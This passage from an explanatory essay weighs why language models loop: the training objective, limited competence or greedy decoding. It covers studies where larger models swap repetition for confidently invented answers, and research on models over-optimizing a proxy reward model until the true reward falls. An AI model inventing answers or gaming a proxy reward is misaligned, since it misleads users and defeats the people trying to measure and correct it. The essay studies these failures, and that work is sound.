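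| Between the distribution of human text and what the loss enforces on a finite sample | Moving 1% of a model's probability to loops barely raises the loss, two of Welleck and colleagues' models had similar perplexity but very different repetition, and training rarely covers the odd contexts a model creates for itself |
| Between the lowest possible loss and the trained model | Pipis and colleagues found students that looped far more than their teacher, and small networks that hedged on hard steps |
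| Between the trained model and the decoding rule | Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 looped under greedy decoding but rarely when sampled, exact search found empty translations, and Chen and Wang showed that truncation can remove the way out of a loop |

Only the top row of the table describes a difference between the objective and people's intentions in the strict sense. That difference contributes to loops indirectly. Human text contains plenty of ordinary reuse but very few loops, so some factor in a lower row has to turn that reuse into loops.

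Networks use copying circuits to reuse earlier text, and training builds these circuits because reuse helps prediction, so the table doesn't give them a separate row.

Self-reinforcement is harder to place. It belongs in the top row if a line that has already been repeated several times in human text is usually repeated again, and in the second row if the repetition usually stops. A researcher could settle this by counting how often a line that appears three times in a row in a large training corpus appears a fourth time, then comparing that frequency with the probability the model assigns to another repeat.

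### The case that the objective is wrong

In the 2018 talk *Why NLU doesn't generalize to NLG*, Yejin Choi discussed why progress in understanding language hadn't carried over to writing it. She showed a hotel review by a small network trained on 350 million words from TripAdvisor. Using beam search, the network recommended the hotel to people who like being "in the heart of the action", repeated the phrase in the same sentence, and then said it was not the place for such people. Choi's first explanation was that the learning objective "isn't quite right", because people don't write to maximize the probability of the next token.

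That is true of people, but likelihood training only teaches a model to estimate how often each token comes next. Beam search looks for the most probable text, so the remark is a better criticism of the decoding rule than of the loss. Choi's remedy fits this reading, because it kept the language model and added four trained critics to help choose between candidate continuations, scoring them for style, relevance, contradiction and repetition.

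Choi also argued that nobody can learn to write just by reading, and that models need to practice writing and get feedback. This is a stronger objection, because likelihood training gives a model no feedback on its own text. But in the talk Choi also blamed the network designs of the time, which tended to ignore distant context, and so didn't treat the objective as the only cause.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) criticizes the loss more precisely, for not distinguishing important errors from unimportant ones. A model can receive the same penalty for reversing the outcome of a trial in a summary as for using an unusual synonym. Similarly, a token that starts an endless loop may add little to the loss, since it may be only slightly too probable at one position.

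The best-known statement of the view is from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls the language modeling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To change the objective, the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers people had written to about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a reward model, a network that predicts which of several answers people prefer, and used reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gave GPT-3's answers.

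Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger and must have been far better at predicting web text, so the result is strong evidence that predicting text better isn't the same as serving users better.

It is weaker evidence about the loss itself. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks. These models won only 27% and 30% of comparisons against the version trained on human-written answers. All three had supervised training, so much of the difference came from the text they learned from. The version with reinforcement learning won 73% of comparisons against the same baseline. Changing the text and adding reinforcement learning both helped, but only reinforcement learning replaced likelihood with another objective.

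Ouyang and colleagues argue that there is a gap between objective and intention, and their examples of unwanted behavior are invented facts, toxic or biased text and ignored instructions. They didn't measure loops, and their argument doesn't depend on repetition, because a model could do all of these things without repeating itself.

### The case that loops are a failure of competence

Ivgi and colleagues instead explain repetition as a fallback that models use when they can't predict what should come next. On this view, a better predictor would loop less even if it were trained on the same objective.

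The experiments used base and instruction-tuned models from several families, mainly Pythia, which comes in eight sizes, but also OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They included partly trained versions of Pythia and OLMo. Most of the experiments used greedy decoding, so that differences between the models didn't come from chance.

They created uncertainty through the choice of questions:

- 95 list questions on common topics asked for 25 answers, although none had more than 15.
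- 100 questions from an existing collection asked for lists such as the manga drawn by a particular artist.
- A further set replaced the people and things in such questions with invented names, so that no correct answer existed.
- Prompts for biographies covered 125 people, from very famous to very obscure.

The researchers classified each answer as correct, invented or a repeat of an earlier one. Larger models repeated themselves less but gave more false answers, and the invented names show this most clearly. The share of false answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in the larger ones. None of the models declined to answer.

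The shift from repeats to invented answers didn't depend on asking for too many answers. When the prompt didn't specify a number, repeats still fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list as Pythia models got larger, and invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2. The same shift appeared in biographies of obscure people. Instruction tuning also replaced repeats with inventions in most models. The largest Llama 3 model was an exception, because after tuning it often stopped early or changed the subject.

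Within a single answer, Pythia-12B tended to give correct items first, then invented ones and finally repeats. This order is partly due to the labels, since an item can count as a repeat only after it has appeared once. But it also fits the idea that a model repeats itself when it has run out of better answers. The change was gradual. In biographies, the weaker models reused so many words that after about 150 tokens, fewer than half of the tokens were distinct. In human passages of up to 512 tokens, the share of distinct tokens almost never fell below 60%.

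Raising the sampling temperature also made Pythia-12B repeat less, but it invented more and gave fewer correct answers. If the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, while sampling at temperature 1 picks a different token 49% of the time.

Discouraging the models from guessing had mixed results. Given examples of short lists that ended when the answers ran out, the Llama models often moved on to a new list, but Pythia and OLMo barely changed. When told to include only facts they were sure of, nearly all the instruction-tuned models invented more.

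The Pythia comparison is good evidence that competence matters, because the data, the loss and the decoding rule were the same for every model size. But uncertainty can't explain every loop, because the Phi-4 reasoning models often got stuck after they had found the answer. Ivgi and colleagues tested only factual recall, so their results may not carry over to code or stories.

The invented titles that replaced the loops may be better evidence of a gap between objective and intention than the loops were. A web page with the heading "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura" would almost certainly go on to list 25 titles, so plausible titles are a better prediction of the page than either a loop or an admission that no such artist exists. Someone who asked for the list would want the admission. As the models became better predictors, they replaced a failure that likelihood training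 discourages with one that it may reward.

Invented titles are harder to notice than repetition. Anyone can see that a list repeats "blue" fifteen times, but a reader has to look up a title to find out that it's invented. A lower loop rate alone is therefore a poor sign that a model is doing what people want.

### Comparison with over-optimizing a reward

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Beam search seems to be an example. More probable text is better up to a point, beyond which it becomes repetitive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured a similar problem in reward models.

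Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, the proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n*, which draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

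At first both scores rose. With more optimization the proxy score kept rising while the gold reward fell, which is what researchers call over-optimization. For best-of-*n*, the gold reward followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original model's, and α and β depend on the proxy. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold reward would peak at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, and then decline. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for 60,000.

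In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers rated a model's responses on a five-point scale. Ratings generally rose with likelihood over much of its range, but the most likely responses did not get the highest ratings. The paper calls this the likelihood trap, and notes that extremely likely text tends to turn into repetition or other nonsense. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) found that good text usually has a log probability near the average for the model's own output, well below the maximum.

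The two cases may also share a cause. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold reward to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it improves answers. A loop is also unlike nearly everything in a language model's training data, so the probability the model assigns to it may poorly reflect how likely people are to write it.

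The two cases differ when the model is perfect. A reward model estimates what people prefer, and if its estimates were exact, raising its score could never lower the gold reward. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies came closer to this, with a smaller β. But even when all of a language model's probabilities are correct, its most probable output can be strange, as with the biased coin.

Likelihood measures how often a text would occur. It was never meant to measure quality, and it can be high for unrelated reasons. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) repeated whole passages two, three and four times and found that perplexity fell as the number of copies grew. That isn't necessarily an error, because a second copy is easier to predict than the first.

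*A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) describes the common assumption that more probable text is better, and cites several studies that used perplexity to assess generated text. The mistake there is in how people used the model, since the model wasn't trained to treat probable text as good.

Decoding also searches much harder than best-of-*n* does. A 200-token passage with a perplexity of 1.5, the average for GPT-2's greedy text, has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁵. Someone who drew 60,000 samples and kept the most probable would almost certainly never see that passage, but greedy decoding finds it by making 200 choices in a row. Once a loop begins, each copy makes the next one more probable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy scored finished answers, so it provided no such feedback during generation.

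The remedies also differ. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling removes nearly all of GPT-2's loops, because greedy decoding doesn't change the model. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so sampling from an over-optimized model still gives over-optimized answers.

Replacing likelihood with an objective based on human preferences brings training closer to what people want, but it introduces a proxy that developers can optimize too far. Direct preference methods have this problem too, even though they don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a formula like Gao and colleagues' also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. Gao and colleagues add that even human labels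 can differ from what people intend, as when a labeler picks an answer that only looks right, though their experiments didn't measure that difference.

### The prediction that scale wouldn't help

Holtzman and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem, because they thought per-word training forces a model to favor "the lowest common denominator" over informative language.

If the problem is that the most probable text is dull and repetitive, the prediction is probably right, but for a different reason, which is that scale cannot make a distribution's most probable outcome resemble its typical ones. Predicting one word at a time isn't the obstacle, because next-token probabilities multiplied together can represent any distribution over whole texts, including one in which writers avoid stating the obvious.

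Fine-tuning with the same per-word loss has had mixed results in reducing the loops users run into. It cut repetition sharply in Llama 2 but increased looping in every Jais 3 model, so the outcome seems to depend largely on the fine-tuning text.

In 2018, Choi had guessed more broadly that more data, deeper networks and more computing power wouldn't be enough for reliable writing. Today's models do write long, fluent text, but we can't tell from their success what scale and likelihood training would have achieved alone. Many of them have also had reinforcement learning on their own output, which is close to the practice with feedback that Choi recommended.

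### What each view predicts

The views are easier to compare when only one part of the system changes. The table treats each as if it were the whole explanation, which few researchers believe:

| Only this changes | If the objective is at fault | If limited competence is at fault | If greedy decoding is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Loops continue | Loops decline if the new text is easier to learn | Loops continue |
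| Loss | Loops decline, even if the new loss doesn't mention repetition | Loops continue wherever the model can't learn the next step | Loops continue |
| Capacity | Loops continue | Loops decline | Loops continue |
| Decoding rule | Loops continue under sampling | Exact loops may decline, but answers stay long or wrong | Loops stop under sampling |

Changing the text has a large effect, which is evidence that the objective isn't the sole cause, but the text doesn't determine everything. Based on the census of very short contexts, Vera Zúñiga suggests that the corpus may determine where a model's text tends to go, while something in the trained network determines whether it stays there. Eight of the 17 models, from seven families, got stuck, so the behavior isn't unique to Pythia.

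General replacements for the likelihood loss have done little to prevent loops, so these results support the objective view less than its supporters might expect. Some replacements could make loops worse. In the hedging example, a model trained with the −*p* loss would do best by giving all its probability to starting over, so it would loop even under sampling. A reward for reaching the answer would discourage the restart, but the model would still have to guess which step to take.

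Greater capacity reduces loops in most of the families that researchers have compared, as the competence view predicts. But training can also limit what a model learns. Pipis and colleagues point out that their small network was large enough to represent the correct solution to the star-graph puzzle, but training failed to find it. A larger network might fail in the same way. Pipis and colleagues also conjecture that for every model, whatever its size, some problems are hard enough to make it loop.

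Unmodified sampling removed nearly all loops in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, which supports the view that decoding causes repetition. Qwen3-4B fits this view less well. In Chen and Wang's tests, it produced an average of 40% of the requested items with unmodified sampling and 34% with its recommended settings, but some outputs from unmodified sampling still looped until they reached the length limit. Greedy decoding can't have caused those loops, because unmodified sampling adds no preference for the most probable token.
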